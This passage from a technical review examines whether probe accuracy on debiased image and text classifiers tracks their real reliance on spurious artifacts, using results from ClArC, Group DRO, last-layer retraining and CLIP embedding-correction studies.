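|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 80 | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Adversary | 96 | 59 | 64 | 69 | 93 | 76 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 | 55 | 72 | 61 | 92 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 64 | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 52 | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 |
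| MINE | 98 | 48 | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 | 52 | 84 | 50 | 97 | 54 |
| MMD | 91 | 72 | 49 | 82 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 98 | 77 | 60 | 93 | 96 |

On all three datasets, rebalancing greatly reduced reliance on the confounder, but it clearly reduced the confounder's separability only on CheXpert. On the digits, the AUC rose from 88 to 97 while the probe's accuracy rose from 80% to 84%. The probe accuracies have no reported spread, so the four-point rise may be noise, but the probe did not get much worse. On OCT, the AUC rose from 74 to 90 while the probe's accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. The OCT AUCs had standard deviations of 15 and 9 points across folds, so the digits are the stronger evidence.

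Even with only two dimensions, $z_1$ can encode stroke thickness without affecting the task output, because the linear task layer uses only one direction and thickness can vary along the other. Rebalancing removes the training benefit of using thickness but doesn't penalise the network for encoding it.

MMD with rebalancing is the extreme case. On the digits its AUC was 97, as high as for rebalancing alone, and the probe read thickness from the task subspace with 98% accuracy. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures like MMD are sensitive to how the features are distributed. The formula they use suggests a simpler explanation:

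$$D_{\text{MMD}}\approx\mathbb E\,k(z_1,z_1')+\mathbb E\,k(z_2,z_2')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(z_1,z_2'),$$

where $k$ is a similarity function and the prime marks a different image. This is close to zero whenever the two pairs have the same distribution, including when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are identical for every image. The penalty therefore doesn't require independence, and it can even push the task subspace to resemble the artifact subspace.

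Distance correlation with rebalancing lowered probe accuracy to 52–55% on all three datasets, with AUCs of 98, 85 and 98. MINE did about as well without rebalancing, but it took 501 minutes to converge on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation. Making the artifact nearly unreadable raised the AUC by only one point on the digits and on CheXpert compared with rebalancing alone. The gain on OCT was eight points, but this is within the spread of the rebalanced networks.

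A low probe accuracy was much more informative about a network's AUC than a high one. Every network with a probe accuracy of 55% or less had an AUC close to the best on its dataset. Among networks with a probe accuracy of 80% or more, AUCs ranged from 88 to 97 on the digits and from 74 to 93 on OCT. Across the ten methods, the Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and AUC was −0.47 on the digits, −0.70 on OCT and −0.89 on CheXpert. Even on CheXpert, rebalancing and the adversary had similar probe accuracies (67% and 69%) but very different AUCs (84 and 64).

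The reversed-test AUC also depends on how well a network does the task, so the drop from the balanced to the reversed test set is a cleaner measure of reliance on the confounder. On CheXpert, the drop was 33 points for ordinary training, 19 for the adversary, 4 for rebalancing and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. On the digits, there was no drop for rebalancing or for MMD with rebalancing, even though the probe could detect thickness in both networks.

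The benefit of correction also depends on how strong the correlation is. When Müller and Berens varied it, none of the methods improved much on ordinary training for the digits until the correlation exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on OCT. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A network trained with a weak planted correlation may therefore have no reliance on the confounder to correct, whatever its probe score.

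### Why the benchmark is not quite a re-probe

Müller and Berens trained every network in the benchmark from scratch, including the ResNet-18s used for the medical images, and corrected none afterwards. The table therefore compares separately trained networks, not one network before and after a correction, which limits what a developer with a corrected network can conclude from it. The results are most relevant to methods that change the training of the whole network, like Group DRO, and provide little evidence about last-layer retraining or the ClArC methods.

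The task subspace also has only two dimensions. Nearest-neighbour methods work better in two dimensions than in a layer with hundreds of neurons, and such a layer has far more directions in which an artifact can stay readable without affecting the output. In the scatter plots for distance correlation with rebalancing, the points in $z_1$ lay close to a line, so the network had practically discarded one of its two dimensions. Müller and Berens leave higher-dimensional spaces to future work.

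The probe reads only $z_1$. The networks with two subspaces learn to predict the artifact from $z_2$, and the same probe applied to $z_2$ detected it with 77% to 100% accuracy. A probe on all four numbers would have found the artifact in every one of these networks, including those where the probe on $z_1$ scored at chance. A developer who re-probed the last layer of such a network without knowing about the split would conclude that the method had failed.

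A nearest-neighbour probe can pick up any clustering by the artifact, even when no straight line separates the clusters. A CAV fitted on the same two numbers could score lower, so the probe accuracies are not directly comparable with a CAV's AUC.

### Planted artifacts in CAV-based correction

The papers on CAV-based correction start from a trained network that already uses a planted artifact, which is closer to the developer's situation. Dreyer and colleagues planted three:

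- They brightened 20% of the hand radiographs from one age group.
- They hid a text message in the lowest bits of 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images in ISIC, depending on the network.
- They stamped a time on half of the ImageNet photographs of one fish, the tench. To strengthen the shortcut, they also stamped 0.1% of photographs from all classes and relabelled them as tench.

They then fine-tuned each network with RR-ClArC for ten epochs, using pattern-CAVs. The table gives accuracies in percent.

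| Artifact | Network | Artifact images, before | Artifact images, after | Clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG-16 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| Brightness | ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 74.2 | 71.1 |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| Hidden message | VGG-16 | 34.9 | 57.0 | 74.3 |
| Hidden message | ResNet-18 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 78.5 |
| Hidden message | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 | 75.6 | 78.7 |
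| Timestamp | VGG-16 | 43.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 |
| Timestamp | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 | 70.8 | 73.9 |

Accuracy on artifact images rose by 11 to 28 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 5.5. Some reliance on the artifacts remained in most cases, most clearly for the hidden message in VGG-16.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the average size of the change in output for a small step along the CAV. For the hidden message in ResNet-18, it fell by a factor of about 75. The TCAV score, which counts only the signs of these changes, fell from 1.00 to 0.76, which would suggest that much of the influence remained. Neither measure matches the accuracy gap between clean and artifact images, which was still seven points. RR-ClArC trains the network to have a small gradient along the CAV, so low sensitivity along the same CAV mostly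 confirms that the training worked as intended. A real artifact shifts the activations by a finite amount, and in a slightly different direction for each image, so it can change the prediction even when this gradient is small.

For P-ClArC, sensitivity is misleading in the opposite way. It more than doubled on EfficientNet-B0 with the hidden message. The reported value must describe the layers after the inserted projection, because sensitivity along the projected-out direction would be exactly zero if the projection counted as part of the head. Those layers can still respond to the direction, although the projection has removed all variation along it.

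In the timestamp experiment, the confounder resembles legitimate evidence for other ImageNet classes, such as the digits on a "digital clock". P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy on the classes that reacted most strongly to timestamps. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on these classes when it penalised only the output for tench. A network corrected in this way should still encode timestamps, so a lower re-probe score in its last layers would be a reason to check whether it can still recognise clocks.

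In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues used the same method with timestamps on 1% of ISIC's melanoma images and with brightened hand radiographs. With pattern-CAVs, VGG-16 improved greatly but EfficientNet-B0 much less. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on timestamped images rose from 55% to 61%, and the share of relevance on the timestamp fell only from 55% to 52%. Its accuracy on brightened radiographs rose from 46% to 61%, whereas Dreyer and colleagues reported 44% to 70% for the same architecture, artifact and type of CAV. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of the training and tuning.

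### Corrections that make the classifier useless

*Reactive Model Correction* also reports that P-ClArC can damage a network, and proposes applying the projection only when needed, for example when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact. On ISIC, the paper corrected networks for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections together, then tested them on clean images and on a set in which every image had a reflection pasted onto it.

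| Network | Clean: original | Clean: P-ClArC | Clean: class-conditional | Reflection: original | Reflection: P-ClArC | Reflection: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 |

The conditional version preserved most of the accuracy on clean images and improved all three networks on images with reflections. Plain P-ClArC did better on reflections only in VGG-16.

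The EfficientNet-B0 row is worth a closer look. After P-ClArC, the network was 51.5% accurate on clean images and 51.7% on images with reflections, so by this comparison it no longer relied on reflections. The paper also reports an F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, of 8.5% on both sets. A classifier that gives every image the same label, correct for a share $p$ of them, has an average F1 of

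$$\frac18\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is 8.5% for $p=0.515$. The network was therefore almost certainly giving nearly every lesion the same diagnosis, presumably "mole", which accounts for about half of ISIC. A linear re-probe on the images used for the CAVs should also score at chance, since the projection used pattern-CAVs. This network would pass a test of reliance and a test of separability, and only its accuracy on clean images shows that it is useless.

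The same thing happened with the synthetic birds. The paper planted a green box in a third of the training images of one species and gave them the other species' label. ResNet-18 was then 12.1% accurate on images with the box, and P-ClArC raised this to 100%. But its accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. VGG-16's fell to 59.9%, and its accuracy on images with the box was 0%. The two clean accuracies sum to 100%, and the F1 scores are again those of constant predictions, so ResNet-18 was predicting one species for every image and VGG-16 the other. Applying the projection only when a detector found a box left ResNet-18 97.6% accurate on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. None of the versions fixed the problem in VGG-16.

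These three papers evaluate the corrected networks by accuracy, relevance and sensitivity, not by fitting a new probe, so they don't show whether the artifact is still separable. For RR-ClArC, a new probe at the correction layer would give the same result as before, because that layer is frozen. But Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 after the 11th of its 13 convolutional layers, and the artifact might have weakened or remained in the two later convolutional layers and the fully connected ones. Re-probing those layers, in addition to measuring accuracy, would have shown whether RR-ClArC removes the artifact before the output or only makes the final layers insensitive to it.

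### When there are only a few artifact images

The planted-artifact papers used thousands of images, but Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on sets of 1,000, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. The artifact matched the label in 98% of images, so each rare combination of label and artifact had only eight training images and two validation images. In an asymmetric version of each set, the correlation held in only one class.

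The datasets included synthetic squares with a background of varying brightness, faces with a watermark of varying opacity, and tissue slides whose colour differs between two hospitals. Delzer and Bender also used, without resampling, a real dataset of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their maturity. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. The test sets for the squares, watermarks and hospitals had at least 400 images in every group, but the follicle test set had only about 150 images in total, so its scores are less precise. The table gives the average and worst accuracy over the four groups, using the true artifact labels.

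| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 |
| Hospital colour, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
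| Hospital colour, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |

Both methods usually helped, and RR-ClArC usually helped more, but neither came close to removing the reliance on watermarks in the symmetric set. P-ClArC did much better here than on ISIC, probably in part because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the head after inserting the projection. The best method overall, which came first in six of nine comparisons, generated altered copies of the training images that changed the network's prediction and had an unbiased model, standing in for a human expert, label them. It used neither CAVs nor artifact labels. Last-layer retraining hardly changed the result on the symmetric squares (51.1% to 52.1%) because the network already classified the 32 fine-tuning images perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from.

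The larger problem was choosing among the corrected networks. Delzer and Bender searched over layers, types of CAV and penalty strengths, and kept the setting with the best average group accuracy on the validation set. In the 1,000-image sets, the validation accuracy of a rare group depended on only two images. The follicle data had more validation images in the rare groups, but the search still selected a P-ClArC model with an SVM-based CAV, which scored 76.6% on the test set. The same settings with a pattern-CAV would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC was also very sensitive to its settings, and good settings did not transfer even between the two versions of a dataset.

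They repeated the experiments with artifact labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, a method that clusters attribution heatmaps to find groups of images the network treats alike. On the symmetric watermark set, the method flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them had one. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. The search had produced a model about as good as the one found with true labels, but that model ranked twelfth on the mislabelled validation images. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with labels from the same method did worse than no correction (68.8% against 72.5%).

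On the 1,000-image sets, a re-probe could not have shown which model to choose either. With two artifact images and 98 clean ones from the same class, the standard error of an AUC of 0.5 is about 0.21 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Using all ten artifact images in the class reduces it to 0.09, but eight of them were already used to compute the CAV. The developer can make as many new artifact images as she needs if the artifact is a watermark or a background. She can't easily do that for a hospital's staining or the size of a follicle, so she would have to collect more images before she could trust either the correction or the re-probe.

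## Audits of debiased models on natural data

Artifacts arise naturally in photographs and text from the web, and an auditor has only labels that say where they occur. The usual image benchmark is CelebA, where a network has to decide whether a person is blond. In this dataset, 94% of the blond people are women, so the network can use sex as a shortcut. Blond men make up 1% of the training images, and a network that relies on sex misclassifies many of them.

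Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained a ResNet-18 on this task in six ways: ordinary training, Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting (which refits only the last layer), and three methods that don't need labels for sex during training. Of these three, Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second time with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to images that are hard for a deliberately biased second network. DebiAN uses a second network to search for the bias.

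Deng and colleagues then froze each network, trained a linear probe on the validation images to predict sex from its last-layer features, and scored the probe on the test images. They also repeated all six with an added penalty on the artifact. The table gives percentages averaged over three random seeds, without and with this penalty. The new biased head test is explained below.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, own head | Worst-group accuracy, new biased head | Probe accuracy for sex |
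|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 / 54.6 | 40.0 / 44.6 | 93.2 / 80.0 |
| LfF | 58.7 / 61.7 | 44.8 / 60.0 | 90.6 / 61.4 |
| JTT | 81.1 / 82.2 | 36.5 / 42.2 | 93.4 / 86.6 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 80.6 / 81.9 | 42.2 / 44.4 | 91.9 / 67.5 |
| DebiAN | 64.4 / 65.4 | 45.4 / 52.6 | 92.8 / 65.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 / 88.0 | 40.7 / 64.1 | 92.5 / 72.2 |

Without the penalty, Group DRO nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, from 43.9% to 86.3%, while the probe's accuracy went from 93.2% to 92.5%. Even this 0.7-point drop may not come from Group DRO, because two networks from ordinary training differed by more. Deng and colleagues separately trained the network that Deep Feature Reweighting starts with, and its probe accuracy was 1.3 points below that of the other ordinary network.

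### A penalty that lowers the probe's accuracy

The added penalty pulls together the average features of men and women who have the same hair colour:

$$L=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the average features of men and women in class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of features. With Group DRO, it lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%.

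The baseline for the 72.2% is the accuracy of a probe with no information about sex beyond what hair colour reveals. A linear probe with a convex loss could do no better than this if the two averages were exactly equal in each class. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,874 blond women, 182 blond men, 8,535 non-blond women and 8,276 non-blond men in the validation set. Women outnumber men in both classes, so the best guess is always "woman", which is right 57% of the time. The probe on Group DRO's features with the penalty is still well above that. LfF with the penalty is close to it at 61.4%, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across seeds.

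The penalty's value doesn't measure how much information about sex remains. The distance it minimises fell to 0.001 or less for all six methods, while the probe's accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 86.6%. Deng and colleagues point out that the distance depends on the scale of the features. A network can reduce it by shrinking all its features and enlarging the weights of the head, which changes neither its predictions nor the accuracy of an unregularised probe. JTT, trained with a penalty weight of 1 instead of 20, had the highest probe accuracy.

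The penalty had a much smaller effect on predictions. Adding it to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points, about the spread across seeds, while probe accuracy fell by 20 points. So on this benchmark, re-probing would have missed the large improvement from Group DRO and indicated a large improvement from the penalty, which hardly changed predictions.

### A new head trained on biased data

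Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of later retraining the head. They froze the features and trained a new linear head on the original training images, in which nearly all blond people are women. On Group DRO's features, the new head had a worst-group accuracy of 40.7%, about the same as on features from ordinary training (40.0%). On features trained with the penalty, it reached 64.1%.

This test measures something between separability and reliance. The new head's accuracy depends on how easily it can read sex, how easily it can read hair colour, and which of the two it learns first. Across the twelve sets of features, the probe's accuracy and the new head's worst-group accuracy have a Spearman correlation of −0.73, so the probe predicts some of the risk, but there are large exceptions. The penalty lowered the probe's accuracy by 24 points for Deep Feature Reweighting and 20 for Group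 DRO, yet the new head gained only 2 points with Deep Feature Reweighting and 23 with Group DRO.

The features retained their information about hair colour. A new head trained on validation images with groups of equal size reached between 79.6% and 84.4% on all twelve sets.

The protection did not last when Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training of each finished model's whole network on the biased images for 30 epochs. Group DRO with the penalty fell from 88.0% to 44.4%, compared with 42.6% without the penalty. Only Deep Feature Reweighting with the penalty kept much of its gain, ending at 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points across seeds. In this experiment, lower probe accuracy therefore gave little protection against further fine-tuning.

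They also froze the features and trained a new head for another task, recognising smiles. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.6% for Group DRO's features but fell from 71.3% to 68.0% for JTT's. It also fell slightly for LfF and by 3.4 points for DebiAN, within a wide spread.

Probes for eleven other attributes show that the penalty removed more than sex. On Group DRO's features, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy makeup, as expected, since both are strongly related to sex in CelebA. Accuracy also fell for some weakly related attributes, by 13.2 points for an open mouth on DebiAN's features and by 9.9 points for black hair on those of Deep Feature Reweighting. For narrow eyes, accuracy stayed between 85.1% and 85.3% for every model. Scores this uniform suggest that the probe was only guessing the more common answer, in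 which case the stable accuracy is not evidence that the models preserved information about this attribute.

Deng and colleagues write that neither the probe nor the new head shows that Group DRO's original head uses sex, and that lower probe accuracy does not prove erasure. They did not correct the probe's accuracy for class balance, ran no significance tests on their three seeds and did not compare the penalty with other methods that act on the features. The numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. In a separate one-seed experiment, LfF with the penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.8%, against an average of 61.7% in the main results.

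### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining is the clearest case of a repaired prediction over unchanged features. A re-probe of those features cannot detect the repair.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) started from a ResNet-50 and used CelebA and Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. It cut every group in the validation set down to the size of the smallest, which in CelebA is the 182 blond men, leaving 728 images for fitting. It then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and averaged the weights over ten such subsets.

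| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before | After | Mean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The paper also tested whether the original network had learned to recognise the birds. A network trained normally on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds nearly as well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

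Izmailov and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks from Group DRO and other group-robust methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with Group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. Refitting the last layer of both networks changed these scores to 90.0% and 91.1%. No group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of their six datasets once both had a refitted last layer. Refitting didn't improve the best Group DRO runs, which suggests that Group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer. This agrees with the CelebA audit, in which Group DRO's features were as easy to probe for sex as those from ordinary training, and as vulnerable to a biased new head.

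This kind of repair can be done without group labels. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) selected training images for which the network's class score was close to zero, removed those that were probably mislabelled, and clustered the rest. One cluster contained blond people with short hair and other features associated with men. Refitting the classification layer on balanced data from such clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds.

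Leaving the features unchanged also limits what the method can achieve. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When the 2022 paper refitted the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images. Later refitting the last layer on biased data can also undo the correction, as the 42.2% for Deep Feature Reweighting in the CelebA audit shows.

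### Can a correction make an artifact easier to read?

In an earlier study of language models, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that a shortcut was easier to decode from corrected models than from uncorrected ones. The models were BERT classifiers of whether one sentence implies another, and the shortcut was word overlap. They measured the correction's success on sentence pairs in which all the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

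The most successful correction for word overlap raised accuracy on the hard cases from 38.9% to 75.3%. The accuracy of a linear probe for word overlap also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%, and its compression, which is higher when a probe needs less data to learn the labels, rose from 3.2 to 4.8. All eight corrections tested on this dataset increased compression and improved accuracy on the hard cases. The scores are averages over five seeds, and the baseline's 38.9% had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the gain on the hard cases is less certain than the gain in compression.

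The way the correction weights its training examples suggests an explanation. A small, weak model first learns the shortcut. The main model's loss on each example is then

$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the correct answer. Suppose 90% of fully overlapping pairs are implications, and the weak model gives "implication" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. Each implication gets a weight of $0.1^\gamma$ and each counterexample $0.9^\gamma$. The total weight of the counterexamples relative to the implications is

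$$\frac{0.1\times0.9^{\gamma}}{0.9\times0.1^{\gamma}}=9^{\gamma-1}.$$

At $\gamma=1$, the counterexamples weigh as much in total as the examples that fit the overlap pattern, so overlap no longer predicts the answer. At $\gamma=2$, they weigh nine times as much, so overlap predicts the opposite answer and is again useful for the network to represent. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that compression increased as they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

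Alternatively, the network may need the information to do the task properly. To see that "the lawyer called the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor called the lawyer", a model has to match the words of the two sentences, which reveals their overlap, and then compare the words' roles. Mendelson and Belinkov remark that more extractable bias is not necessarily bad. They also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as verb tense and sentence length, and found only slight differences between corrected models and the fine-tuned baseline, so the corrections had not made everything easier to extract.

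The relationship is less regular than the headline result suggests. On SNLI, a second dataset of sentence pairs, two corrections lowered the compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, while raising accuracy on the hard cases from 48.4% to 62.0% and 55.7%. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated compression with the improvement on hard cases across corrections, for seven combinations of dataset and artifact. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each comes from only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own.

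The later image studies do not show that artifacts generally become easier to read after correction. In the CelebA audit, probe accuracy was between 90.6% and 93.4% after the five standard corrections, compared with 93.2% after ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues compared linear classifiers for the artifact before and after training on the target data. On CelebA, sex became harder to read in many models, while on Waterbirds the background did not become consistently easier or harder to read. Müller and Berens also found mixed results for rebalancing. As with BERT, successful corrections often left the artifact readable. An increase as large as BERT's could still have gone unnoticed on CelebA, because the audit reports only accuracy, which was already above 90%.

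### Editing embeddings after training

Other corrections leave a large pretrained model unchanged and edit its output. The vision-language study *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* provides the clearest example of a correction that hardly affects separability. It examines SFID, which uses a random forest to pick the 100 of CLIP's 512 dimensions that are most useful for predicting the attribute, then replaces their values with averages from images for which the forest was unsure.

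The study proposes a subspace method, SPD, as an alternative. SPD removes a chosen number of directions by iterative nullspace projection, then adds the same vector to every image's embedding to keep the embeddings in their usual range. The table gives the percent accuracy of new probes on FairFace, each predicting the attribute the method was meant to remove.

| Attribute | Original | SFID, 100 dimensions | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
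|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

Overwriting single dimensions fails because an attribute spreads over many dimensions, and the remaining 412 still carry enough of it for a linear probe to detect. Attributes also share dimensions. Of the 100 most useful dimensions for gender, 37 were also among the 100 most useful for race.

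Removing more directions can have a larger unwanted effect on other attributes. Removing ten directions for age lowered the gender probe's score from 94.7% to 55.5%, which is lower than after removing ten directions for gender itself. With five directions removed, scores for the other attributes mostly changed by less than a percentage point, although removing age lowered the race probe's score from 71.4% to 69.6%.

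The study then applied SPD with five directions to downstream tasks, so the two methods' effects on separability and on predictions can be compared. In one task, CLIP classified people's occupations, and the study measured unfairness as the average difference between demographic groups in how often CLIP predicted each occupation. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, this difference was 11.60 points originally, 10.15 after SFID and 9.94 after SPD, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9. Although SPD had removed much of the gender information that SFID left almost perfectly readable, the two methods had practically the same effect on the predictions. The probes used a different set of photographs from the occupation task, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives no sign that low probe accuracy was necessary for the improvement.

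### Corrected features that did worse than untouched ones

In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure, in which the correction made predictions less robust. Their main example is UrbanCars, a composite dataset in which cars appear with two shortcuts, an urban or rural background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They trained linear heads on frozen CLIP embeddings, with and without several published corrections. The main score is accuracy in the worst group of images in which both shortcuts point to the wrong class.

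| Embeddings | Worst group, both shortcuts wrong |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 38.7 |
| PRISM | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true shortcuts given | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts given | 21.0 |
| RoboShot | 8.1 |

PRISM gives a language model the class names and asks which attributes might be spurious. It then generates descriptions that contain those attributes and learns a projection of the embeddings that ignores them. PRISM-mini projects out the directions of the attributes' text embeddings, and RoboShot also uses directions that a language model proposes. Both versions of PRISM did better when given the true shortcuts, but still worse than the untouched embeddings. The scores are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the group has 62 images. PRISM classified 2 of them correctly and the untouched embeddings 24, a difference far too large to be chance.

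Mertia and colleagues did not fit a probe for the background or the object on the corrected embeddings, so they did not measure whether separability fell. Their accuracies suggest that the shortcuts remained readable to some extent. With PRISM, worst-group accuracy was 32.3% when the background was misleading, 33.1% when the object was, and 3.2% when both were. A head that could not use the shortcuts would have about the same accuracy in all three cases. Because the head is linear, the shortcut information must be at least partly linearly readable. But the accuracies do not show whether the corrected embeddings contain less of it than the original ones.

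They attribute the result to overlap between the text directions for the two shortcuts, which have a cosine similarity of 0.58. They argue that removing one direction therefore leaves part of the other, and the head shifts its reliance to what remains. They also argue that removing several directions damages information about the class, and the drop in overall accuracy from over 80% to 61.5% with PRISM supports this.

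Losing class information could make the head rely more on a shortcut even if the shortcut became harder for a probe to detect. Suppose an embedding has one direction for the class and one for a shortcut, both with noise of variance 1. The class shifts the first direction by ±1.5, the shortcut shifts the second by ±2, and the two agree in 95% of training images. A least-squares head then correctly classifies 54% of the images with a misleading shortcut. If a correction reduces the two shifts to ±0.5 and ±1.5, the accuracy of a probe for the shortcut falls from 98% to 93%, which looks like a small improvement, but the refitted head's accuracy on the misleading images falls from 54% to 14%.

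Mertia and colleagues propose a correction that needs no description of the shortcuts. They collect pairs of images from different classes with very similar embeddings, and 94.8% of these pairs share at least one shortcut. They train a 768 × 768 matrix to push the pairs apart while pulling dissimilar images of the same class together. A new linear head reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy on the transformed embeddings, compared with 38.7% on the original ones. The matrix starts as the identity and normally stays invertible during training, so an unregularised linear re-probe should predict the background and the object about as well as before, apart from any change caused by rescaling each embedding to length one. The gain would then come from the larger separation between the classes, which makes the class easier for the new head to learn than the shortcuts.

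## Evidence that a readable artifact may go unused

A probe is trained on artifact labels, while a classifier's final layer is trained on task labels, so the probe may detect band-aids almost perfectly even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on them. The CelebA audit is consistent with this, since sex was still readable from the network after Group DRO had nearly doubled worst-group accuracy. Studies that also intervene on the network, or refit its classifier without the attribute, test the argument more directly.

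### Three ways for two tasks to share features

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that information readable from a network may go unused. It responds to Gichoya and colleagues, who froze a network trained to detect disease in chest radiographs and showed that a new final layer could be trained to predict patients' race. They concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues call this test the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). It amounts to probing the last hidden layer without a before-and-after comparison.

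They illustrate the problem with points that have a colour (blue or orange), a shape (cross or circle) and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A network learns to classify colour, and a probe is then trained to detect shape.

- In scenario A, colour depends only on $x_1$ and shape only on $x_2$. The network needs only $x_1$, so the probe fails.
- In scenario B, both tasks need both features but combine them differently. For example, colour could depend on the sign of $x_1+x_2$ and shape on the sign of $x_1-x_2$. The probe reads shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to the network's output.
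- In scenario C, both tasks combine the features in the same way, so a network that solves one has largely solved the other.

A high probe score rules out A but does not distinguish B from C, and the network is likely to use shape only in C. Glocker and colleagues therefore describe a positive SPLIT result as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses an attribute.

They then applied SPLIT to four versions of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, using CheXpert radiographs. The first was trained to detect disease on images from all patients, and the second on images from White patients only. The third was trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth had random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two.

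| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
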